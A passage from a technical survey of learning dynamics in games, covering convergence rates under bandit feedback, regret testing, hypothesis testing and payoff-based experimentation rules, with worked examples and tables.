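Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025), in *The Harder Path*, proved that no rule can match the 1/√t of averages if the players don't see each other's actions. Their proof uses a game in which each entry is the chance that the row player loses 1 to the column player:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2/3 − η | 1/3 + η |
| **Down** | 1/3 | 2/3 |

In equilibrium, the column player plays each column half the time whatever η is. The row player plays Up with probability 0.59 if η is 0.05 and 0.43 if it is −0.05, so he has to learn the sign of η. But when the column player plays his equilibrium strategy, each row loses exactly half the time whichever sign η has, so the row player learns nothing about it.

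If the column player instead plays Left with probability 1/2 + d, Up loses with probability 1/2 + d/3 − 2dη. Only the last term depends on the sign of η, and one round provides information of order d²η² about it. To learn the sign in t rounds, the row player needs t·d²η² to be of order 1. If d could stay at 1/2, he could detect an η of order 1/√t. But if both players must keep the gap below f in every round, d and any η whose sign the row player doesn't know can be at most of order f. Then t·d²η² is at most of order t·f⁴, and setting t·f⁴ equal to 1 gives f = t^(−1/4).

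If only the expected gap must be small, the column player can move far from equilibrium in a fraction f of the rounds and play the equilibrium exactly in the rest. The information is then of order t·f·η², and the same calculation gives a limit of t^(−1/3). Fiegel and colleagues prove this limit for the expected gap and a limit of t^(−1/4) for its root mean square.

Their simplest matching rule uses rare trials of this kind. In round t, both players take a step of Exp3-IX with probability t^(−1/3), and otherwise play their average strategies from the earlier steps. In a million rounds they take about 15,000 such steps, which brings the error of the averages to around 0.008, ignoring constants. By then the chance of a trial has fallen to 0.01. The players have to share a random number before the game so that their trials happen in the same rounds. A second rule avoids this, but the players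 must know the length of the game in advance.

*Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2026) removed both requirements. With high probability, its rule has a gap of order t^(−1/4), up to a logarithmic factor, in every round t. The rule replaces entropy with the *log barrier*, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities, which falls without limit as any probability goes to zero. At a strength of 0.01, a firm with this bonus charges High in 3.8 percent of rounds, compared with once in 72 billion rounds under entropy. The probability of a bad action falls in proportion to the strength of the bonus, and it stays higher for actions that lose less payoff.

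The next table compares the rates, leaving out constants, logarithms and the number of actions:

| Guarantee | Gap after t rounds | Rounds for a gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Average strategies under no-regret rules | t^(−1/2) | 10⁴ |
| Current strategies, best possible in expectation | t^(−1/3) | 10⁶ |
| Current strategies, log barrier | t^(−1/4) | 10⁸ |
| Current strategies, playing the running average | t^(−1/5) | 10¹⁰ |
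| Current strategies, fading entropy | t^(−1/8) | 10¹⁶ |

With many actions, the log barrier can have a worse bound than playing the running average. Zhang calculated that the proof for the log barrier needs about d⁸/ε⁴ rounds with d actions per player, against d/ε⁵ for the running average. With ten actions, the bound for the log barrier is better only if ε is below 10⁻⁷. Both are upper bounds, and Fiegel and colleagues expect the constants to be reasonable in practice. Zhang's *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) extends the t^(−1/4) rate to Markov games, where the players' actions affect which payoff matrix they face next. The result assumes that the players can reach every situation from every other, whatever they do.

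Seeing the opponent's actions removes the obstacle in Fiegel's game, because a row player who sees the columns can estimate each cell separately even when the column player is at equilibrium. Hait, Li and colleagues (2026) use such estimates in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* to reach a rate of t^(−1/2). Even with observed actions, uniform trials with probability λ shrink the gap only at rate t^(−1/4). Cells that require a trial by both players come up in a share λ² of the rounds, so their estimates have errors of order 1/(λ√t), which must be balanced against a loss of about λ a round from the trials themselves. Hait and colleagues do better by adding a log barrier to the estimated game, which they solve only about log t times in t rounds. Zhang's rule for observed actions improves the dependence on the number of actions and reaches √(d/t), the best possible rate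 up to logarithms.

### Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics

Regularised rules need a strength for the bonus and a schedule for weakening it, and a schedule that suits one game may not suit another. Zhang and Stella (2026), in *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks*, avoid both with *Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics*, a model from evolutionary game theory. Let k(a) be the amount by which the expected payoff of action a exceeds the player's current average, or 0 if it does not. The probability of a changes at the rate

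x′(a) = k(a) − x(a) Σ k(b).

A firm that always charges High has k(Low) = 0.25, so the probability of Low starts rising at the rate 0.25. Under exponential weights, the probability of Low would stay at zero because its rate of change is proportional to its current value.

In a zero-sum game, the sum of the squared excesses k(a)² over both players' actions falls towards zero, its value at an equilibrium, because the effects of the players' moves on each other cancel, as in the regularised game. In continuous time the excesses shrink like 1/t. With steps of size t^(−2/3), Zhang and Stella's bound for noiseless payoffs implies they shrink like t^(−1/3).

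This doesn't contradict the limits of Fiegel and colleagues, because Zhang and Stella assume that each player sees a payoff for every action, including those he didn't take. The payoffs may be noisy, but noise leaves a permanent error. At a mixed equilibrium, every action in use has an excess of 0, and noise makes some of them look better than average. The rule responds to these apparent gains but ignores apparent losses, since k is never negative, so the errors don't average out. For two actions and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the theorem guarantees only that a player can gain at most 0.38 by switching.

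The rule did better in the experiments than this bound suggests. Zhang and Stella compared it with a regularised rule, adaptively perturbed mirror descent, on noisy versions of rock-paper-scissors in which one kind of win pays 12 and the others 1. Their rule approached the equilibrium faster and more smoothly, but the regularised rule sometimes ended closer to it. When they moved the large payoff from one kind of win to another, in stages of 1,250 or 2,500 steps, their rule adapted quickly. The regularised rule was slower, and no single setting of it worked well throughout. Neural-network versions gave similar results in two small poker games, with a clear advantage only when the size of the bets changed.

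### Strict equilibria in general games

Outside zero-sum games, less is known about whether the current strategies converge, but there are results for strict equilibria. *Survival of the strictest* (2021) shows that under a broad family of regularised no-regret rules, players who start close enough to a strict equilibrium converge to it with probability as close to one as desired, even if they see only their own payoffs. In the example game, as long as the row player plays B at least 90 percent of the time, the column player's expected payoff is at least 0.9 from R and at most 0.1 from L. R's cumulative lead over L therefore keeps growing, and noise in single payoffs matters less and less. At a mixed equilibrium, the actions each player uses have the same expected payoff, so no such lead pulls the players back.

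The result is local, and the players may start near a bad equilibrium. In the game where two players each get 1 if both choose A, 10 if both choose B and 0 otherwise, both pure equilibria are strict. If each player starts by choosing B with probability below 1/11, A gives both of them a higher expected payoff, and they tend towards the equilibrium where each gets 1.

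## Regret testing in general games

In general games, the convergence results for players who adjust their strategies gradually cover only starting points near a strict equilibrium. The *regret testing* rule of Foster and Young works from any starting point, because a dissatisfied player draws a new mixed strategy at random instead of adjusting his old one. When both players of a finite game follow this rule, they come to spend almost all their time near an equilibrium, although each sees only his own payoffs.

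### A day of play

Foster and Young describe a player who stores his mixed strategies in hats. Each hat holds h tickets, each ticket names an action, and drawing a ticket at random produces a mixed strategy. With two actions and ten tickets there are eleven hats, from no heads tickets to ten. The player then follows four steps:

1. He keeps one hat for a *day* of s rounds. In each round he draws a ticket, plays the action on it and puts the ticket back.
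2. In any round the telephone may ring, with probability λ. While he is on the phone, he absent-mindedly picks an action uniformly at random.
3. In the evening he works out his average payoff from the rounds when he was off the phone. He also works out, for each action, the average payoff from the rounds when he picked it on the phone.
4. If some action's phone average beats his ordinary average by more than a tolerance τ, he picks a new hat at random, and every hat has a probability of at least γ. Otherwise he keeps the old one.

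Suppose the players of the example game intend to play (T, L), with λ = 0.1 and a day of 10,000 rounds. The row player experiments with B about 500 times. The column player's own experiments make him play R in 5 percent of rounds, so the row player averages about 0.975 from B and 0.475 from T. His estimated regret is close to 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.01. This is well above τ = 0.1, so he is practically certain to draw a new mixed strategy. The column player earns about 0.95 from L and 0.05 from R, so he keeps his strategy.

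The comparison is fair without importance weights. The opponent uses one hat all day and his phone calls don't depend on the row player's, so he plays the same mixture of L and R against B in the trials as against T in the ordinary rounds.

### Inertia and search

In Matching Pennies, a player who always moves to the better action ends up in a cycle. Suppose instead that both players use regret testing with eleven hats each and a tolerance of 0.05, and that a win pays 1 and a loss 0. Ignoring measurement noise, both players would keep their hats only if each hat had five heads tickets.

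The players cannot reach the equilibrium by changing one hat at a time. If the row player has five heads tickets and the column player has six, the column player wins half the time whatever he does, so he is satisfied. The row player could win 60 percent of rounds by always showing heads, so he gives up his hat, even though it is the equilibrium one. The players reach the equilibrium only if both change hats on the same evening and both pick five heads, and the chance that both pick five is 1 in 121. Both often change on the same evening, because both are dissatisfied at 68 of the 121 pairs, and when only one is, the new hats he draws at random soon make the other dissatisfied too. The search takes about 230 days on average.

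Once the players are at the equilibrium, only noise in their regret estimates can make them leave. With 100,000 rounds a day and λ = 0.05, each action gets about 2,500 trials, and the standard error of an estimated regret is about 0.01. A false alarm requires an error five times that large, which happens on roughly one day in 600,000. The players thus search for about 23 million rounds, or 230 days, and then stay at the equilibrium for hundreds of thousands of days.

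Foster and Young call these two elements *search* and *inertia*. Inertia keeps the strategies fixed long enough for the players to measure their payoffs, and random search keeps the players from cycling.

A player can usually switch to the action with the best phone average and draw a random hat only occasionally. In the example game, this takes the players from (T, L) to (B, R) in two days, since the row player switches to B on the first evening and the column player to R on the second. In Matching Pennies, they would mostly cycle through the pure strategies and would find the equilibrium only through the occasional random hats.

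### Why play stays near equilibrium

Foster and Young's main theorem covers every two-player game with finitely many actions and payoffs between 0 and 1. For any ε > 0, the players' late behaviour is an ε-equilibrium with probability at least 1 − ε, provided that τ and λ are small enough and h and s are large enough.

The proof compares the chance of leaving a near-equilibrium with the chance of finding one. Suppose neither player could gain more than τ/2 by changing his intended strategy. Trials raise what a player could gain by at most 2λ, and λ is small enough to keep this below τ/4. To drop his hat, he must therefore misjudge his regret by more than τ/4. He makes about λs/m trials of each of his m actions, and averages of that many payoffs rarely err so much. Foster and Young show that the chance of either player changing hats that evening is at most

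12m·e^(−λτ²s/256m),

which shrinks exponentially as the day gets longer. A player who could gain more than 2τ, by contrast, changes hats with a probability above 1/2.

If the players' hats are far from equilibrium, they reach a fixed target pair very close to an equilibrium within two days with a probability of at least about γ³/8. A longer day does not reduce this chance. If both players could gain more than 2τ, both change hats with a probability above 1/4, and they then draw the target pair with a probability of at least γ². If only one is dissatisfied, he may first draw a hat that leaves both dissatisfied, as in Matching Pennies, and the next day they can both move to the target.

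In the long run, play must enter the target as often as it leaves. Let π be the long-run share of days that the players spend at a given wrong pair. Over two days, the probability that they start at that pair and move to the target is at least πγ³/8, and the probability that they leave the target is at most twice the expression above. So π is at most 16/γ³ times that expression. Since there are at most 1/γ² pairs, the total share of days spent at wrong pairs is at most 16/γ⁵ times the expression, and the exponential soon outweighs these powers of γ as s grows.

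This argument needs changes when a player has a dominant strategy, because his opponent may be unable to cause him enough regret to make him switch. The player eventually draws the dominant strategy and almost never gives it up, so his opponent has plenty of time to find a best reply.

### The parameters and their size

The limits in the theorem are explicit. The last column gives their values for a two-by-two game and ε = 0.1:

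| Parameter | Limit | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance τ | at most ε²/48 | 0.00021 |
| Exploration rate λ | at most τ/16 | 0.000013 |
| Tickets per hat h | at least 8√m/τ | 54,306 |
| Smallest chance of a hat γ | at most 1/(number of hats) | 1/54,307 |
| Rounds per day s | at least (1,000m²/λτ²)·ln(100,000m/ε²γ⁷) | 6.6 × 10¹⁷ |

The limit on λ keeps a player's trials from causing regrets that look like reasons to change. The hats need enough tickets for some pair of them to lie within about τ/8 of an equilibrium. The limit on γ follows from the probabilities of all the hats adding up to one. The day must be long enough for the exponential to outweigh the powers of γ, but γ enters only through a logarithm, so even a very fine grid of hats adds little to the day's length. Most of the length comes from 1/(λτ²), because a player needs on the order of 1/τ² trials of each action to measure regrets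 as small as τ, and he makes a trial only once in 1/λ rounds.

The tolerance τ is so small because of the case with one dissatisfied player. In the proof, he moves to a strategy that makes his opponent dissatisfied, but keeps a little of his old strategy so that he stays dissatisfied too. How dissatisfied he can make his opponent depends on d, the smallest number for which some player has a strategy that always earns within d of a best reply, whatever the other player does. The mixture leaves the first player with a possible gain of only about dε/8. Foster and Young therefore require τ to be at most ε²/48 and, unless d is zero, also at most d²/48.

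This extra condition causes trouble in games where a strategy is almost dominant. Foster and Young's example is a coordination game with a small positive δ:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 1 | 1 − δ, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 1 − δ | 1, 1 |

A player who uses A can never regret it by more than δ, so his opponent can do little to make him change. But A is not dominant, so he may still give it up before the opponent has had time to adjust. For ε = 0.1, the values in the table cover every two-by-two game except those with a d between 0 and 0.1. If δ is 0.01, τ has to fall to about 0.000002, and a day grows to about 10²⁴ rounds. Foster and Young found no game in which the rule fails for this reason, and they leave open whether the condition is necessary. This difficulty doesn't arise in the example game, where B is dominant for the row player and d is zero.

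At one round per second, a day of 6.6 × 10¹⁷ rounds lasts 21 billion years, longer than the universe has existed. Each player would try each action about four trillion times in that day. If the players of the example game drew new hats uniformly, the search would take about 6,900 such days, because only 23 of the row player's 54,307 hats would satisfy the row player, and then only 12 of the column player's hats would satisfy the column player. Halving ε makes the day about 70 times longer.

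These values are sufficient for the proof and are not measured times. With them, the chance of leaving a near-equilibrium on a given evening is below 10⁻³⁰⁰, and the last step of the proof would still hold with a day about an eighth as long. The Matching Pennies players above needed days of only 100,000 rounds because their few hats happened to include the exact equilibrium and they could use a tolerance of 0.05. Players who don't know the game can't choose their parameters that way.

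### Tightening the parameters over time

To reach the Nash equilibria themselves, Foster and Young tighten the parameters in stages, a procedure called *annealing*. Stage k uses the limits for a small number ε_k, which falls to zero as k grows. Every evening the current stage ends with a small probability, chosen so that stage k lasts on average 2k²/ε_{k+1}² times as long as stage k+1 needs to settle down. At any late time, the players are therefore very unlikely to be in the unsettled beginning of a stage.

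In every two-player game, the strategies then converge in probability to the set of Nash equilibria. The condition on d is no longer needed, because any positive d exceeds ε_k from some stage on.

The rule needs little memory. A player with m actions stores 2m + 3 numbers: a payoff total and a count for each action and for the ordinary rounds, plus the stage number. But all players must share the stage number, so they need a common signal for when to change their parameters. The version with fixed parameters requires less coordination. Foster and Young note that a dissatisfied player may wait a random number of days before changing hats, and that players may base their tests on different numbers of past days.

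### Testing a model of the opponent

Three years earlier, Foster and Young had combined inertia and random search in another rule, *hypothesis testing*, for players who know their own payoffs and see each other's actions. Young (2007), in *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning*, describes the two-player case. Each player picks a random model of his opponent, a fixed mixed strategy, and plays a smoothed best response to it. In each round he starts a test with probability 1/s. During a test he records how often the opponent uses each action over s rounds. If these frequencies differ from the model by more than a tolerance, he picks a new model at random. Otherwise he keeps the old one.

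In hypothesis testing, a player tests his model of how the others play, whereas in regret testing he tests how well his own strategy performs. Hypothesis testing requires no trials to learn payoffs, because the player uses his payoff matrix to work out what each action would earn against his model. He therefore can't use the rule if he doesn't know the matrix. In every finite game, with any number of players, behaviour under hypothesis testing converges in probability to the set of Nash equilibria if the players tighten the rule's parameters slowly enough.

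Neither rule is designed to favour good equilibria over bad ones. Yang and Wu (2025), in *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games*, change hypothesis testing to favour good ones. After a model passes its test, the player may still replace it, with probability ξ^f(u), where ξ is a small number, u is his expected payoff and f is an increasing function. He therefore experiments less often when his expected payoff is higher.

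In the earlier game, both players get 1 at (A, A) and 10 at (B, B). With f(u) = u and ξ = 0.01, a player replaces his model after a passed test with probability 0.01 at (A, A) and 10⁻²⁰ at (B, B). Eventually both players replace their models at the same time and move to (B, B), where they stay far longer. Yang and Wu prove that as ξ shrinks, the players spend nearly all their time at approximate equilibria that maximise the lowest value of f(u) among the players. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) extends such tests to games in which the situation changes from round to round. In these games, a player checks how much better the best-fitting alternative explains his observations than his own belief does.

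### Any number of players, one equilibrium

Foster and Young proved their theorem for two players. Germano and Lugosi's *Global Nash convergence of Foster and Young's regret testing* extends the rule to any number of players and proves a stronger kind of convergence. In the basic version, *experimental regret testing*, players know their own payoffs and see all actions. Each player draws a mixed strategy uniformly from all possible ones, rather than from a hat, and plays it for a day of T rounds. He then computes how much more each fixed action would have earned against what the others actually did. If some action would have beaten his average payoff by more than a threshold ρ, he draws a new strategy. Otherwise he draws a new one with a small probability κ.

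These unprovoked draws make it easy to prove that the starting point doesn't matter in the long run. With N players, all of them redraw on the same evening with probability at least κ^N, whatever has happened before. After M days, the probability of any set of strategy profiles therefore differs from its long-run value by at most (1 − κ^N)^M. With three players and κ = 0.01, all three make unprovoked draws on the same evening about once in a million days.

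Players reach equilibrium as they do in Matching Pennies, but with more steps. If some players are satisfied but their strategies aren't part of a near-equilibrium, the dissatisfied players have a positive chance of drawing strategies that make one of the satisfied players dissatisfied too. After at most N − 1 such steps, everyone is dissatisfied, and then all players draw at once and may draw strategies near an equilibrium. Germano and Lugosi prove that this whole sequence occurs within N days with probability at least c₁ε^c₂, where c₁ and c₂ depend on the game. With suitable ρ, κ and T, the strategies are an ε-equilibrium with probability at least 1 − ε after enough days.

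As long as the parameters stay fixed, play keeps moving from one near-equilibrium to another, so the long-run frequencies of joint actions converge only to an average of ε-equilibria. In the Battle of the Sexes, for example, the couple can end up seeing each film about half the time while hardly ever going to different cinemas.

Annealing alone does not stop the strategies from wandering, because the search would restart with each new set of parameters. Germano and Lugosi therefore have each player in stage k draw new strategies only from within a radius of √ε_k of the last one he used before the parameters changed. If he finds a regret above ε_k^(2/3), he searches the whole range again. The numbers ε_k must have a finite sum, for example ε_k = 2^(−k). For large enough k, the probability that stage k ends away from an equilibrium is at most ε_k, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma this happens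 only finitely often. After the last failure, the players make ever smaller moves around one point, so their strategies converge almost surely to a single, randomly determined Nash equilibrium.

The schedule can't depend on the game, since the players don't know each other's payoffs. Germano and Lugosi let κ fall so fast, as ε_k^k, that it eventually meets the requirements of any game, whatever its constants. This makes the days grow longer very quickly. With ε_k = 2^(−k), a day has about 820,000 rounds in the third stage, 24 billion in the fourth and 10¹⁶ in the fifth. All players must also move through the stages together. Talebi conjectures that the rule fails if they don't, and regards the rule mainly as a proof that convergence is possible.

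### Trials under own-payoff feedback

Players who see only their own payoffs can use the same rule by running trials. Each day, a player picks n rounds at random for each of his actions and plays that action in them. He then compares each action's average payoff in its trials with his average over the remaining rounds. Germano and Lugosi let n grow like the cube root of T, the number of rounds in a day, so longer days have more trials, but the trials take up a smaller share of the rounds. With two actions, a day of a million rounds has about 100 trials per action, which is an exploration rate of 0.0002. A day of a billion rounds has about 1,000 trials per action, and the rate falls to 0.000002.

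Each player tries each action only about T^(1/3) times in a day of T rounds, so the players' trials rarely coincide. If two players have two actions each and a day lasts a million rounds, each player makes 200 trials, and on average only 0.04 of these coincide with the other player's. So on most days no player's trial disturbs another's, and the chance of a collision shrinks like T^(−1/3).

Rare trials make the days much longer, though. A player who sees the others' actions and knows his own payoff matrix learns something about every action in each round. If 10,000 such rounds give him the accuracy he needs, a player who sees only the payoffs he receives needs about 10,000 trials of each action. At the cube-root rate, this takes a day of 10¹² rounds.

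### The cost of searching at random

Germano and Lugosi estimate that experimental regret testing needs on the order of 1/ε^C rounds, where C grows at least in proportion to the total number of actions of all players. This number therefore grows exponentially with the number of actions, and also with the number of players, since each player adds actions. By contrast, players can reach an approximate correlated equilibrium in a number of rounds that grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions.

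The exponent comes from drawing strategies at random. In Matching Pennies, two uniform draws put both players' probabilities within 0.01 of the equilibrium about once in 2,500 attempts. In a version with ten actions per player, where the equilibrium uses each action with probability 1/10, each player has nine free probabilities because the ten must sum to 1. Two uniform draws put all eighteen within 0.01 of the equilibrium about once in 3 × 10¹⁹ attempts. More precise measurements of regret would not help, because players use them only to reject strategies, not to find better ones.

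In *Using Adaptive Consultation of Experts to Improve Convergence Rates in Multiagent Learning*, Hines and Larson (2008) object to this blind search and to players being unable to tell whether they have reached an equilibrium. They propose FRAME, in which a player searches mostly near his current strategy and accepts a new one only if it lowers his regret. With some probability, he takes the candidate from an "expert", which is another learning rule. They tested FRAME 1,000 times on Shapley's version of rock-paper-scissors. With random candidates, the players took up to several hundred thousand iterations to come within three decimal places of the equilibrium. When three quarters of the candidates came from a smoothed form of fictitious play, they needed only a few hundred. A badly chosen expert slowed convergence but did not prevent it.

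These figures are not running times for regret testing, because Hines and Larson assume that all strategies are public, so a player can compute his regret exactly in each iteration. If he saw only his own payoffs, he would need a whole day of trials to get the same information.

### Games with ties

Germano and Lugosi's convergence to an exact equilibrium holds for *generic* games. In such a game every equilibrium is *regular*, which means roughly that a small change in the payoffs moves it only slightly. The same must hold in the smaller games that remain when some players are restricted to fewer actions or, with rare exceptions, fix their mixed strategies. If the payoffs come from a continuous distribution, the game is generic with probability one. But many games that economists write down are not, such as this one, in which a firm (rows) decides whether to enter a market and the incumbent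 (columns) whether to fight:

| | Accommodate | Fight |
|---|---|---|
| **Enter** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Stay out** | 1, 4 | 1, 4 |

If the firm stays out, the incumbent gets 4 whatever he has planned. Payoff tables of games in which players move in turn often contain such ties. Besides (Enter, Accommodate), every pair in which the firm stays out and the incumbent fights with probability 1/2 or more is an equilibrium. When Talebi ran experimental regret testing on this game, with days of 10,000 rounds, the players stayed near whichever approximate equilibrium they reached first.

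For games with ties, Germano and Lugosi prove convergence only to an ε-equilibrium. Before play starts, each player adds a small random number to every entry of their own payoff matrix. The altered game is generic with probability one, and its equilibria are approximate equilibria of the true game. In the entry game, if the incumbent's random numbers make accommodating slightly better when the firm stays out, (Enter, Accommodate) is the only equilibrium left. If they make fighting slightly better, the firm may also stay out in equilibrium. Germano and Lugosi think players could reach exact equilibria by shrinking the random numbers over time, but they don't prove it.

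They also state the ε-result for own-payoff feedback. It is unclear how the players would carry out the random changes with this feedback, because a player who can't see the others' actions doesn't know which entry of his matrix his payoff came from.

Foster and Young left open whether regret testing itself works in all finite games with three or more players. Yongacoglu, Pavel and colleagues (2024) remove one possible obstacle in *Paths to Equilibrium in Games*. They study *satisficing paths*, sequences of strategy profiles along which a player already playing a best reply never changes his strategy, while the others may switch to any strategy. They prove that in every finite game, with or without ties, a satisficing path leads from any profile to a Nash equilibrium. Regret testing follows such paths if one ignores noise and tolerance.

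At each step of the path, the dissatisfied players move to strategies that leave them dissatisfied and make at least one more player dissatisfied. If everyone becomes dissatisfied, they can all move to an equilibrium together. If at some point the dissatisfied players can't make anyone else dissatisfied, they move to an equilibrium of the game among themselves, and the other players are satisfied there too. The path has no more steps than there are players.

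The theorem shows that a path to equilibrium exists, but not that players will find it. In the proof, the analyst chooses every step and knows the equilibrium at the end, whereas random draws from a continuous range of strategies hit an exact equilibrium with probability zero. Players whose measurements of regret are noisy also need a positive tolerance, and a player whose regret is within that tolerance must keep his strategy, which rules out some of the steps in the proof. Yongacoglu and colleagues don't know whether their theorem still holds with even a small tolerance.

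## Recall, trial and error, and the search for pure equilibria

Regret testing is slow because players who draw mixed strategies at random rarely land close to an equilibrium. If the game has a pure equilibrium, finding one is easier because they only have to search finitely many cells of the payoff matrix. A player who knows his own payoffs and sees the others' actions can check whether he is playing a best reply but not whether the others are, so he can't tell when play has reached an equilibrium.

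In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell ask how much such players must remember to find a pure equilibrium and stay there. Under a *one-recall* rule, a player's next move depends only on his own payoff matrix and the last profile. A *two-recall* rule uses the last two profiles instead. Neither rule may depend on the round number.

### One round of memory or two

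One round of memory is not enough, as this game shows:

| | γ | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| **γ** | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| **α** | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **β** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The only pure equilibrium is (γ, γ). If some one-recall rule led to a pure equilibrium in every game that has one, a player who is already best-replying would have to repeat his action. At (α, α), for example, the row player is best-replying. Hart and Mas-Colell change the column player's payoffs so that (α, α) becomes the only pure equilibrium. The row player must then stay at α, or play would leave the equilibrium. He has the same payoffs and sees the same profile in the original game, so he must stay at α there too.

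In each of the four cells without a γ, exactly one player is best-replying. Only the other player can move, so at most one of them switches to γ. Once the row player is at γ, the column player earns 1 from any of his three actions, so he is already best-replying and never moves to γ. The same holds with the roles reversed, so play never reaches (γ, γ) from any other cell.

The ties against γ cause the problem. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that one round of memory is enough in a two-player game where every action has a unique best reply. A player repeats his action if it was a best reply and otherwise picks one at random. In the example game, starting from (T, L), the column player repeats L while the row player tosses a coin until it gives B. Then the row player repeats B while the column player tosses a coin until it gives R. Play reaches (B, R) after four rounds on average.

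With three players, one round of recall can be too little even without ties. In Hart and Mas-Colell's example, each player wants to differ from the one before him, except that all three get their highest payoff if they all play γ. If they start at (α, β, α), only one player is ever dissatisfied, so at most one plays γ at any time. Such games are rare when there are many players. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) considers games with unique best replies, at least one pure equilibrium, and a large number of players compared with the number of actions. If players switch to best replies but sometimes stay put, play reaches a pure equilibrium in all but a small share of these games, and that share shrinks exponentially with the number of players.

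Two rounds of memory are enough in every game with a pure equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell's rule has one condition. If the last two profiles were identical and the player was best-replying, he repeats his action. Otherwise he picks an action uniformly at random. The proof sorts the possible memories into four classes:

| | Latest profile is an equilibrium | Latest profile is not an equilibrium |
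|---|---|---|
| **Last two profiles identical** | Everyone repeats his action forever. | Someone is not best-replying and randomises, so the profile may change. |
| **Last two profiles different** | Everyone randomises and may happen to repeat the equilibrium. | Everyone randomises and may happen to hit an equilibrium. |

From any of the other three classes, the players have a positive chance of reaching the top left class within three rounds, and they can't leave it, so they get there with probability one. Because they all see a profile repeat, they all test it at the same time, and anyone who fails his test breaks it up. From (T, L), played twice, the players of the example game need about 21 rounds on average. The search takes much longer in large games. Ten players with two actions each, all choosing at random, hit a given cell twice in a row only about once in a million rounds.

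*Uncoupled Automata and Pure Nash Equilibria* (Babichenko, 2007) measures memory by the number of states in a machine that carries out the learning rule, and finds the smallest number that guarantees players will reach a pure equilibrium in every game that has one.

### Keeping a trial action that pays more

A player who sees only his own payoffs can't use the two-recall rule, because he can't tell whether the profile repeated or whether he was best-replying. He has to try his other actions, and Hart and Mas-Colell expect that he must do so even at what looks like an equilibrium.

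Marden, Young and colleagues (2009) propose three rules of this kind in *Payoff-Based Dynamics for Multiplayer Weakly Acyclic Games*. Under each rule, a player plays a *baseline action* except when he makes a trial.

*Safe experimentation* is a learning rule for games in which all players always receive the same payoff. Each player stores a baseline action and the highest payoff he has received. In each round he picks an action at random with probability λ and otherwise plays his baseline. If his payoff exceeds the stored one, he stores the new payoff and makes the action he just played his baseline. Since payoffs are identical, all players update in the same round, and their new baselines together form the profile that produced the higher payoff.

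In the earlier game, both players get 1 at (A, A), 10 at (B, B) and 0 otherwise. At λ = 0.1, each tries B in 5 percent of rounds, so they first try it together after about 400 rounds on average and then keep it. Marden and colleagues prove that for small λ the players are eventually at the best equilibrium with a probability as close to one as desired. The players can also let λ shrink like t^(−1/n), where n is the number of players. This is the fastest rate in the earlier comparison at which all n players still try actions at the same time infinitely often.

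*Simple experimentation* drops the assumption of equal payoffs. A player stores his baseline action and a baseline payoff, which is what he last received without making a trial. If a trial pays more than that, he adopts the new action and the new payoff. If it doesn't, he keeps both old ones. In the example game, suppose that each player receives the mean payoff of the cell exactly. Play might run as follows, leaving out rounds in which nothing changes:

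| What happens | Payoffs | Row player's baseline | Column player's baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both play their baseline actions | 0.5, 1 | T, 0.5 | L, 1 |
| The row player tries B | 1, 0 | B, 1 | L, 0 |
| The column player tries R | 0.5, 1 | B, 0.5 | R, 1 |
| The row player tries T | 0, 0 | B, 0.5 | R, 0 |
| Both play their baseline actions | 0.5, 1 | B, 0.5 | R, 1 |

When the row player moves to B, the column player's payoff falls by 1, and he doesn't know why. His baseline payoff drops to 0, so when he tries R he notices that it gives him a higher payoff. At λ = 0.1 the players take a little over 40 rounds on average to get from (T, L) to (B, R).

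At (B, R), a single trial changes neither player's baseline action. The players leave only if the row player tries T, which lowers the column player's baseline payoff to 0, and both players make a trial in the next round. The column player then receives 1 from L and adopts it. This happens about once in 8,000 rounds, and he usually returns to R within a few dozen rounds.

Marden and colleagues prove that this difference is general. Leaving a profile that isn't an equilibrium takes one trial by the right player, but leaving an equilibrium takes at least two trials in the same round or in quick succession. As λ shrinks, two such trials become much rarer than one, so the players spend nearly all their time at equilibria.

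The theorem requires a *weakly acyclic* game, one in which players can reach a pure equilibrium from any profile by switching actions one at a time, with each switch raising the payoff of the player who makes it. The example game meets this condition. So do congestion games, such as one where drivers choose routes and slow each other down. For these games, Marden and colleagues show how to set tolls so that a planner's preferred outcome is an equilibrium. The three-by-three game above fails the condition, because the only improving moves from (α, α) cycle through the four cells without a γ. *Generalizing Better Response Paths and Weakly Acyclic Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and colleagues, 2024) defines a wider class of games for players who experiment whenever they fail to best-reply.

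Both rules rely on exact payoffs. Under safe experimentation with random payoffs of 0 or 1, a single lucky 1 sets a record that no later trial can beat. Simple experimentation is less fragile but still leads to mistakes. Suppose a player's better action pays 1 with probability 0.6 and his worse one with probability 0.4. He leaves the better action after 16 percent of his trials of the other action, and the worse one after 36 percent. However small λ is, the better action is his baseline only about 69 percent of the time.

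*Sample experimentation* handles noise by averaging. Each player keeps a baseline action for a phase of m rounds, tries the others with probability λ, and compares the average payoffs at the end. If some actions beat the baseline by more than a tolerance, he switches to one of them at random or, with a fixed probability, keeps his baseline, so that the players don't always switch at the same time. The method resembles regret testing, except that a dissatisfied player chooses among actions that did better instead of drawing any strategy at random. The tolerance must be smaller than the smallest difference between two of a player's payoffs, and λ must be small compared with both.

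In the example game with random payoffs, a tolerance of 0.25 and λ = 0.03 meet these conditions. Each player makes about 300 trials in a phase of 10,000 rounds, so a wrong comparison is very unlikely. If each player stays put half the time, the two moves from (T, L) to (B, R) take about four phases, or 40,000 rounds, compared with about 40 rounds when payoffs are exact.

### Young's four moods

Simple experimentation can fail in games that aren't weakly acyclic because players only switch to actions with higher payoffs. *Learning by Trial and Error* (Young, 2008) adds a second kind of search. Each player stores a benchmark action, a benchmark payoff and one of four moods: content, hopeful, watchful or discontent.

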